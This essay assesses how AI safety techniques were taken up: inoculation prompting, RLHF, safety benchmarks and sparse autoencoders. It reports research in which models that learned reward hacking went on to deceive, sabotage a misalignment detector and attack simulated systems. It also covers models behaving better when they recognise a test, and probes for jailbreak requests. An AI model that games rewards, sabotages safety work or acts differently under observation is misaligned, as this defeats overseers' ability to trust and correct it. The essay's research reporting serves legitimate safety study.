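In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which The Decoder described in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people and sabotage work. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Prompts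 that allowed cheating during training greatly reduced the deception and sabotage, while strict warnings against cheating made them worse.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it already uses the technique in real Claude training as a backstop, in case some reward hacks go undetected. This is stronger evidence than a successful trial because it concerns models that the company builds for use. But "backstop" suggests that the main defence is to prevent or detect cheating. The statement also doesn't specify which models were involved, what share of training used the technique or how much difference it made. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) wanted to imitate Anthropic's set-up in *Conditional misalignment*, but had to presume what kind of training algorithm the company used.

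#### Misbehaviour that returns

The first tests of inoculation prompting mostly compared models without the special instruction. Such comparisons can't show whether a model never learned a behaviour or learned to show it only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that an inoculated model could return to broad misbehaviour when told that it writes insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues studied this more systematically. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, models that received a request in that format claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these made the claim at most 1% of the time without any special instruction. When given the training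 instruction, the nine models where inoculation had worked made the claim close to 100% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

The effect depends on the inoculation prompt and the training data. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the wording was very close to that used in training. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The original instruction then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions produced none. Anthropic's production training may therefore be less vulnerable than the Hitler experiment suggests, but nobody outside the company can check this.

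Later studies have tried to improve the method or explain its failures:

- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests whether the instruction should accompany every training example. The researchers kept the requests and answers the same and changed only the prompts. On average across six set-ups, models kept more of the wanted behaviour and showed less of the unwanted one when clean examples had an ordinary prompt instead. In one set-up, which involved a poetic style, an ordinary prompt made the unwanted behaviour more common.
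- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves part of the process to an earlier stage of training and marks the unwanted behaviour with an invented word. Cues about quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation still raised the rate of misalignment from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51 on questions like those in training.
- *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that revive a behaviour most strongly also put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. This is a correlation in one family of models, so the similarity may not be what causes the behaviour to return.

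Anthropic may still have been right to use the method. Dubiński and colleagues argue that it may help if developers know its limits. A company that uses it as a backstop and also tests its models with cues from training could gain some protection.

It can be hard to tell from test results whether a company still uses the method, because a low rate of reward hacking in a system card could come from inoculation, better training exercises or closer monitoring. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct sign that people at Anthropic still think it useful. The researchers deliberately trained a large model in 80 environments where it could cheat, and it went on to attack computer systems in simulated tests. Commenting on the project, one of them said that laboratories would need techniques like inoculation prompting, together with better checks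 on their training environments. This remark is a recommendation for future training and doesn't show which current models, if any, were trained with the method.

#### Who deserves the credit

The adoption is hard to attribute to either team because their papers appeared almost simultaneously. According to Wichers and colleagues, Tan's team worked on the method concurrently and proposed its name. They also credit a concurrent project by Azarbal and colleagues, which used the method in reinforcement learning. If any one of these projects had not existed, Anthropic could probably still have learned about the method at around the same time.

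The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had earlier found that training a model on insecure code caused little broad misbehaviour if users in the training data asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a form of inoculation.

Suppose three projects each had an independent 60% chance of finding the technique. The chance that at least one succeeds is 84% with two projects and 93.6% with all three, so each project adds less than 10 percentage points if the other two go ahead. The actual projects were not fully independent, since Azarbal also co-wrote the paper by Wichers and colleagues. If they tended to succeed or fail together, each probably added even less.

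The same overlap is evidence that the result is correct. Two largely separate teams found the same basic effect using different models and datasets, which is much closer to a replication than a second citation would be. A funder could therefore become more confident in the technique while giving each team less credit for its adoption.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what people prefer. AI laboratories have used RLHF for much longer than inoculation prompting, and people still disagree about how much its use has helped safety.

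*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train AI systems towards goals that are hard to write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to score behaviour in a way that predicted these choices, and the system trained to earn high scores. This worked on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Some complex new behaviours took about an hour of a person's time to teach.

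*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a review, describes the 2017 work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep learning. So even in this case, the best-known paper deserves only part of the credit for the method's later success.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. People ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train models called InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its programming interface in January 2022, and in November it released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way.

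AI laboratories adopted RLHF in the strongest sense, using it to train products that millions of people soon used. This showed that RLHF was useful. But judges may prefer an answer because it is honest, because it avoids harm or because it does what they asked. A company would have had good commercial reasons to adopt RLHF even if it had done nothing for safety.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended his work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that training on human judgments was the simplest plausible way to align a model, and that researchers had to get it working before they could study harder cases, where people can't tell whether an AI system's action is good. He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up dangerous progress. Companies could have got much of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers,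 and the more important RLHF became, the more likely it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. He did not think all progress on RLHF was progress on alignment.

If others would have developed RLHF anyway, its inventors are responsible for less of its harm, but they also deserve less credit for its benefits. If companies would have adopted the same technique a year later without them, most of the toxic answers it prevented would have been prevented anyway. The case for a large positive effect therefore depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time, such as starting earlier on the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

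Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, are more sceptical of this kind of work. They discuss the charge that alignment with human preferences has become "business alignment", or training models to be good at tasks such as summarising text and completing code. They distrust verbal arguments on either side, so they measured how closely popular tests of human preference follow general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the correlation among chat models was 0.79, and some of the best models without chat training scored higher than many chat models. They concluded that developers can improve on these tests without making models safer. Their criticism is of how people measure preference alignment, so RLHF may or may not have also reduced risks that the tests don't capture.

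Later work suggests that the benefit was real but limited in scope. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of the data Anthropic used to teach Claude 4 good behaviour came from ordinary chat. That was enough when people mostly used models to chat, but not for models that use software tools to act on their own. MacDiarmid's team similarly found that RLHF made a model that had learned to cheat appear aligned in conversation, but the model still misbehaved in programming tasks. RLHF may therefore have made the misbehaviour harder to notice.

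### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Laboratories also adopt benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A developer that reports a higher score on a safety benchmark gives the impression that its safety work succeeded. Ren and colleagues asked how often the score might have risen simply because the model was more capable. They call it "safetywashing" when people present improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

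They began with twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the scores in a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. After standardising each column, they found the single direction along which models differed most, known as the first principal component, $PC_1$. Each model's capabilities score is its position along that direction:

$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

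This single capabilities score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models across the twelve tests. The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They treated a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

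| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preference between two answers | 0.62 |
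| Discrim-Eval | Differences in decisions about social groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Many benchmarks used to measure safety ranked models much as an ordinary test of ability would. Their scores often correlated about as strongly with the computing power used to train the models as with the models' ability. On sycophancy, however, more capable models did worse, so a company could not have improved its score just by building a larger model of the same kind.

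Developers may also use a benchmark in ways its creators never intended. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the text supplies the answer and another where it doesn't. The first set mainly tests reading comprehension, and its correlation with general ability was 0.77. BBQ's creators clearly presented this set as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and others reported it as a safety result.

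A high correlation with model capability is not enough reason to dismiss a benchmark. If more capable models repeat fewer dangerous falsehoods, the improvement is real, even though safety researchers may not have caused it. The correlation is more useful for judging the counterfactual value of the researchers' work than for judging whether a given model is safe.

A correlation across models can also hide the effect of changing a single model. The Brier score, which measures how well stated probabilities match outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. But as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, it may still be a good way to compare methods for making a single model less overconfident. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

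The sample is also small, at 26 models. The correlation of 0.62 for Chatbot Arena has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, which includes values that the researchers would call low. The true uncertainty is probably greater because several models came from the same families. The small sample is less of a problem for the highest correlations in the table.

Ren and colleagues recommended that developers of new safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with general ability. They also suggested that tests of how a model tends to behave may be less prone to safetywashing than tests of what it knows, though they warned that each test needs checking. Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of reward hacking and sabotage are closer to tests of behaviour. *Safetywashing* may have had little influence on this, since companies have plenty of other reasons to test the behaviour of models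 that act on their own.

TruthfulQA is also still used, sometimes more carefully. Dubiński and colleagues used it to compare GPT-4o before and after they trained it on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Comparing a model with its earlier version largely avoids the problem of differences in general ability. The trained model did as well on TruthfulQA as the original and gave no misaligned answers to the researchers' ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

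## Being built on and being abandoned: sparse autoencoders

A later project extends a result, in the strict sense, when the project would fail if the result were false. Extension is therefore better evidence of value than a mention. Abandonment is harder to interpret, because researchers may abandon a method when it doesn't work, when it has become routine, or when they would rather work on something newer. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, are a useful case because one leading team largely stopped developing them in 2025 while other researchers kept building on them.

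### Telling extension from mention

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the earlier result was wrong and ask what would be left of the later paper. Suppose a paper about a lie detector for language models cites an earlier study of dishonest models only in its introduction. If that study was wrong, the paper would lose one sentence. But if the detector relies on an internal signal reported in the study, and the signal was a quirk of the study's data, the detector should fail on new data.

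Extension often tests only part of a result, though. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and separated four claims that researchers tend to run together:

- The method recovers structure that is really there.
- A description of a feature correctly predicts when the feature is active.
- The model uses the feature in its own computation.
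- The feature helps with a practical task.

Some of the studies use features to improve document search. The search can work well even if the language model doesn't use those features, so its success shows that the features are useful but is only weak evidence that they explain the model.

Even an experiment on the model itself can succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an example by Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which changing a model's internal activity along a certain direction changes its answer as predicted. The direction has two parts. One tracks the concept but doesn't affect the answer, and the other affects the answer but is normally inactive. The edit uses the first part to activate the second, so it changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Someone could build a working tool on this edit even though the explanation behind it is false.

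### Why researchers abandon a method

A fall in the number of papers looks much the same whatever caused it. Other evidence can help to identify the reason.

| Reason | What has happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Tests show that a central claim is false | Failed replications or predictions, after which even committed users stop |
| Superseded | Another method does the same job better | Direct comparisons on the same task, and users who switch to a named alternative |
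| Absorbed | The method has become routine | Fewer papers about it but steady use in code, often without a citation |
| Too costly | The method works but isn't worth the price | Use continues in rich laboratories and rises when someone makes it cheaper |
| Out of fashion | Interest has moved elsewhere | Work falls without new evidence against the method |

Citations to a method can fall because it has been refuted or because it has become so standard that researchers use it without citing a source, as they do when taking an average. These have opposite implications for the method's value. The reasons researchers give for abandoning a method are useful evidence, but every method has flaws, so someone who leaves to follow fashion can usually name one. It helps to check the timing, because if most people left before anyone had demonstrated the flaw, it probably wasn't why they left.

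### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to read concepts from this list, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and recipes. This is called polysemanticity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) described sparse autoencoders as a "particularly promising direction" for dealing with it.

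A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. The hope is that it corresponds to a concept a person can name, such as French text or a request for medical advice. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations for activations $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $n$ numbers, and a dictionary of $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than $n$:

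$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{d}.$$

The autoencoder learns the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the lists of constants $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ during training. The first equation calculates how active each feature is. The function $\sigma$ might, for example, replace negative values with zero, which switches those features off. The second equation adds up the active features to produce $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, a reconstruction of the original activations. A common training objective is to minimise

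$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $\Omega$ is a penalty for using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

In a toy example, the activations are $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the features $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder could add three times $(1, 0)$ to four times $(0, 1)$, or use five times $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the penalty favours the single feature. Researchers don't have to specify which concepts to look for, which is a large part of the autoencoder's appeal. But the objective only rewards short and accurate descriptions, so $(0.6, 0.8)$ need not be a concept that the model uses.

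Trained autoencoders have several known defects. They may split one concept among several features, or a specialised feature may absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive in a sentence about dogs because the dog feature already carries that information. Researchers can measure such failures in artificial data built from known features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 known features, in which a common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model to compare with the result.

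### The growth of work on the method

LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of forum posts, includes an interim report on the method from December 2022 and a link to Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* from October 2023. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic research on them. The same year, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI published work on scaling it, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models.

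The review by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes one study from 2023 and 18 from 2024. The researchers selected which studies to include, so these counts are incomplete. They dated each study by the version they used, so a 2024 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. They warn against reading the figures as a growth curve.

Much of this early work extended the training method without testing whether the features were the model's own concepts. Researchers often tried to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active features, which they could have done even if none of the features matched a concept the model used. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team says it learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether the method could provide an interpretable representation of any activation.

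### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful. They reasoned that if the method would eventually help with ambitious safety problems, it should already let people do something new. They chose to test it on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safeguards. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model complied.

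The main competitor was a linear probe, which calculates a score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ from the activations $\mathbf{x}$ and learns the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. The researchers compared it with probes that used only one or a few sparse autoencoder features. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data because it could use all the information in the activations. They expected the other probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because the linear probe might learn accidental patterns in its training data, while the others might have to rely on relevant concepts such as danger or violence.

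They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks that the probes had never seen. The researchers also turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, for example by asking the model only to repeat the text in capitals, so a detector could not succeed just by looking for alarming words.

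The researchers applied the probes to a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Probe | Familiar data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
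| Single feature | Much worse, failing to fit even the training set | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Fits the training set and does well on similar examples | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | Lower by less than 0.003 | Lower by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with fine-tuned ones |

The last row suggests that the autoencoders had discarded relevant information. If the differences are in AUROC, the linear probe would put about 1 in 1,000 out-of-distribution pairs in the wrong order, and the same kind of probe on the original autoencoders' reconstruction would get about 49 in 1,000 wrong.

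The first autoencoders had not been trained on real chat responses, so the researchers fine-tuned them on chat data to make the comparison fairer. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probes. The summary of their post is harsher than some of the detailed results, in which probes with five or more features "largely" close the gap and the best single feature from a fine-tuned autoencoder comes close in some cases. The linear probe still performed better, but repeating only the summary may give the impression that the autoencoders found almost nothing.

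#### A use in cleaning the data

The autoencoders did help find mistakes in the datasets. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to represent question marks. The researchers then noticed that the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by learning this difference and then failed on a harmful question.

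Before training the final probes, they removed the accidental differences that the autoencoders had revealed. The linear probe benefited from this, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar problems without autoencoders, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. The autoencoders were therefore useful in this case but perhaps not necessary.

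#### The team's conclusion

Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The probing results alone would not have convinced the team, but other studies had also found disappointing results in probing, steering and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. The known successes tended to involve simple concepts or rather contrived tasks.

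The team still expected the method to remain valuable for investigating mysterious failures, and they thought its defects might be fixable. "Harmful intent" might also be a fuzzy human category that depends on many concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no single feature for it. The team was open to returning to the subject if someone made progress on the main problems.

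### Whether the test was fair

Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used sparse autoencoders, argued that the task was a poor test of them. Even if an autoencoder perfectly divided the activations into concepts people understand, a probe using only a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general.

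Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features. In one of his projects, researchers took a classifier that relied partly on gender, then identified and removed the features connected with gender, without labelled data that isolated gender. But a much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later worked on the same task. This made Marks less confident that his approach would work on harder problems, though he still thought the argument for it was sound.

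Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is one thing people want from such a tool, so failing at it counts against the tool whatever the explanation. A slightly worse result would not have worried him, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. He stressed that he had changed his mind because of the evidence as a whole.

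The objection seems right about the original hope that features would be the model's own concepts. If the model represents harm slightly differently from the people who labelled the data, an autoencoder could capture the model's concept accurately and still score worse than a probe trained on the labels. One reader of the post suggested testing whether the features predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. But the objection doesn't make the method a good practical detector, because someone who needs to find harmful requests wants to match the labels, and a linear probe does that better with less compute.

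Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that sparse autoencoders are much better than simple methods on important tasks. If they are, a given test might still have a 40% chance of a negative result, because researchers may pick an unsuitable task. If they aren't, the chance might be 90%. One negative result would lower the 50% to about 31%, and three independent ones would lower it to about 8%. The real results were not fully independent, because they mostly involved concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance, and Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team had also co-written the unlearning study. A cautious reader's estimate would therefore stay well above 8%.

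### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change by Google DeepMind's team, which had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks as its main aim. The team recommended that researchers instead choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on current models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

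The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. The auditors took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it, which made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. The rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple technique. The team notes that the subtraction could in principle have introduced misalignment, but doubts that it did.

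In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and need hypotheses. When they already know which concept they want to detect or change, he said, linear probes and steering do better. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

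*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several examples of discoveries made with sparse autoencoders. In a study of hallucinations, researchers used them to find features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Changing those features could make the model invent an answer or deny knowing something it knew. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and sparse autoencoders helped others find it. The searchers also had the training data, though, and Marks notes that searching it by meaning was a good alternative. The team cites one counterexample to its general view of detection, in which autoencoders seemed better at recognising personal information, but they were outperformed when the data were only in English.

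Other researchers object to judging interpretability by short-term tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this approach has a hidden flaw, and describes traditional interpretability as a slow bet whose benefits no one can specify in advance. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have planned their work around its practical effects. The DeepMind team grants that some of the field should pursue such research, but thinks curiosity already attracts more people to it than its value justifies. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability.

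### Work on the method in 2026

Many researchers continued to work on sparse autoencoders after the negative results. Lamsiyah and colleagues' sample of 138 studies includes 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. Only 17 of the 138 are mainly about safety or alignment. Another 61 are mainly about the design of the autoencoders or methods for studying their features, and the rest cover subjects such as document retrieval and speech. Most of this uptake is therefore, at best, indirect evidence of value for AI safety.

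Google DeepMind itself contributed to the continued use of the method. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, presents a much larger collection of free tools for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, although the team had "deprioritized fundamental research" on such tools. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they released the collection in response to "a surge of recent work" with sparse autoencoders. Counting the release as a renewed endorsement by DeepMind would therefore partly count other people's enthusiasm twice.

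Some groups may have avoided sparse autoencoders because training them for a large model is expensive. The release of free ones removes most of that expense. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) already cites the new collection. A rise in use after the release would suggest that cost had held people back, but the available counts can't separate the release's effect from the general growth of the field.

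Other researchers are changing the method. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies it to chunks of text, while *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates explanations of features. Related methods may partly replace it. Transcoders are trained to imitate what a component of the model does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs a set of activations. Cross-layer transcoders extend this imitation across several layers. Natural language autoencoders, which are newer, explain activations in words. If researchers move to these methods, the number of papers on sparse autoencoders could fall even though researchers still use the underlying idea. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would transform the field either, because transcoders share many of the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

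Some newer tests cast doubt on how researchers had judged the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a study in which Heap and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to both trained models and models with random weights. In several settings, features from the two kinds of model received similar average interpretability scores. Features that people can describe therefore don't necessarily reveal anything the model has learned. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports that features can hide several meanings or duplicate one another.

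Direct comparisons still often favour simpler methods. In a test of controlling which language a model answers in, a simple direction in the activations scored 84.5 and one from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise people with a known target to start with a well-tuned probe or a simple direction, and to consider a sparse autoencoder when they want to explore or ask many questions of the same model. Their advice is close to DeepMind's conclusion, but their review relies on some of the same studies, so it isn't fully independent support.

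### What a score based on uptake would have suggested

A funder might have scored sparse autoencoders by the number of papers about them or by whether leading laboratories were developing them. The two scores would have agreed in 2024 but not afterwards.

| Date | Papers | Leading laboratories | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Rising from very few | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all building on the method | The method could scale and produced features that people could often describe, but its practical value was unclear |
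| End of 2025 | Still rising | Google DeepMind had stopped most basic research but released new tools | Good for finding hypotheses, usually worse than simple methods for known concepts |
| October 2026 | Higher again | Related methods were becoming more important | Much the same, with new doubts about interpretability scores |

At the end of 2024, both citations and later use would have ranked sparse autoencoders among the great successes of interpretability. That ranking was too optimistic about the original hope of getting a clean and complete list of a model's concepts. It was more accurate about the method's value for exploration, but few of the people who cited or built on the method had compared it with simpler alternatives for that purpose.

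At the end of 2025, the number of papers would have suggested growing success, while DeepMind's decision could have suggested failure. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga recalls people saying that the method didn't work, and calls this an overcorrection. The evidence supports him, because the method had helped people discover things. But the rising paper count wasn't good evidence that the original hope was coming true. By October 2026 the count would have been even more misleading, since it had kept rising despite about two years of disappointing comparisons.

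DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders fits more than one kind of abandonment. The team predicted that their features would generalise better, but this failed on the task it chose. An older, simpler method was better at detecting known concepts, so sparse autoencoders never really displaced it. The team still keeps them among its tools, as one would expect if it had partly absorbed the method. Fashion may explain some of the wider loss of enthusiasm, but DeepMind made its decision after specific tests and gave reasons that others could check.

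The team also said that sparse autoencoders did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. Even if a tool is helpful and twenty groups are using it, a funder could be right not to pay for a twenty-first. A count of papers would show the funder how many groups were already working on the tool, but not how much another would add.

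## The delay before uptake, and attempts to forecast it

Researchers were still publishing more papers on sparse autoencoders in 2026, more than a year after Google DeepMind reported its negative results. Some disagreed with DeepMind, but others may have started their projects before the results came out. A count of papers or citations reflects decisions researchers made months or years earlier, so anyone judging a recent result by its uptake has to wait for that uptake or forecast it.

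### From publication to a counted citation

Before a citation appears in a database, someone has to read the cited paper, do new work, write it up and publish it, and the database has to index the new paper. Suppose a researcher reads a safety paper a month after it comes out, runs experiments for five months and writes for another month. She submits her paper to NeurIPS, which in 2025 took submissions in May and met in December. If the database takes another month to index her paper, the citation appears about 15 months after the safety paper came out. If she posts a preprint when she submits, and the database covers preprints, the citation appears after about eight months.

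A passing mention of a paper can appear much sooner than a citation from a project that builds on it, because an author can add a reference to a finished paper in an afternoon. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that authors discover many of their references only after the early stages of a project. A paper's first citations are therefore probably shallower than its later ones, and a count after six months may include hardly any from projects that depended on the result.

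Other forms of uptake take different lengths of time. Anthropic reported using inoculation prompting within two months of its publication, whereas Google DeepMind's main test of sparse autoencoders came out more than a year after *Towards Monosemanticity* made the method popular. Careful tests take time, so people can easily praise a method before evidence against it appears.

### A model of how citations accumulate

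Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, looked for a regular pattern in the citations of individual papers, mainly using 463,348 physics papers from the *Physical Review* journals. Papers with the same number of citations after five years often ended up with very different totals. Early and late citations were correlated for most papers, but the correlation broke down for the discoveries eventually cited most.

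Their model combines three effects. Papers with many citations are easier to notice, so they attract more, which is called preferential attachment. Interest in a paper fades as later work absorbs its ideas. Papers also differ in fitness, which stands for how new and important other researchers think they are. The chance that a paper gains a citation at time $t$ is proportional to

$$\eta \, c(t)\, P(t),$$

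where $\eta$ is its fitness, $c(t)$ is the number of citations it already has, and $P(t)$ is a curve that rises and then slowly falls as the paper ages. From this, Wang and colleagues derived a formula for the total number of citations by time $t$:

$$c(t) = m\left[\exp\left(\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right) - 1\right].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $t$ is the time since publication, in days in the example below.
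- $m$ is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set to 30.
- $\lambda$ is the paper's relative fitness, which also takes into account how fast the literature is growing.
- $\mu$ determines how soon the citations arrive, with a higher value meaning later.
- $\sigma$ determines how widely they are spread over time.
- $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the number in the brackets grows.

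After a very long time $\Phi$ is close to 1, so the paper's final citation total is $m(e^{\lambda} - 1)$, which depends on $\lambda$ but not on how quickly the citations arrive. Wang and colleagues treat fitness, $\lambda$, as a measure of the research community's response and deliberately avoid estimating a paper's intrinsic value, so a high $\lambda$ does not mean that a paper is correct.

Suppose three papers all have $\sigma = 1$. Paper A has $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\mu = 7$, paper B has $\lambda = 2.5$ and $\mu = 8$, and paper C has $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\mu = 6$. For paper A after one year, $\ln 365$ is about 5.90, which is 1.10 below $\mu$. $\Phi(-1.10)$ is about 0.136, and 1.5 times that is 0.204. Since $e^{0.204}$ is about 1.226, paper A has about $30 \times 0.226$, or 7, citations.

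| Time since publication | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 years | 55 | 35 | 3 |
| 10 years | 83 | 98 | 3 |
| 20 years | 99 | 200 | 3 |
| Final total | 104 | 335 | 3 |

Paper A leads for about eight years, but paper B ends up with more than three times as many citations. A funder who used a two-year or even a five-year window would wrongly rank paper A higher. After one year, no formula could distinguish paper B from paper C by citation count alone, although paper B's final total is about a hundred times higher. A low early count can mean that a paper will gain citations slowly or that few people will ever cite it.

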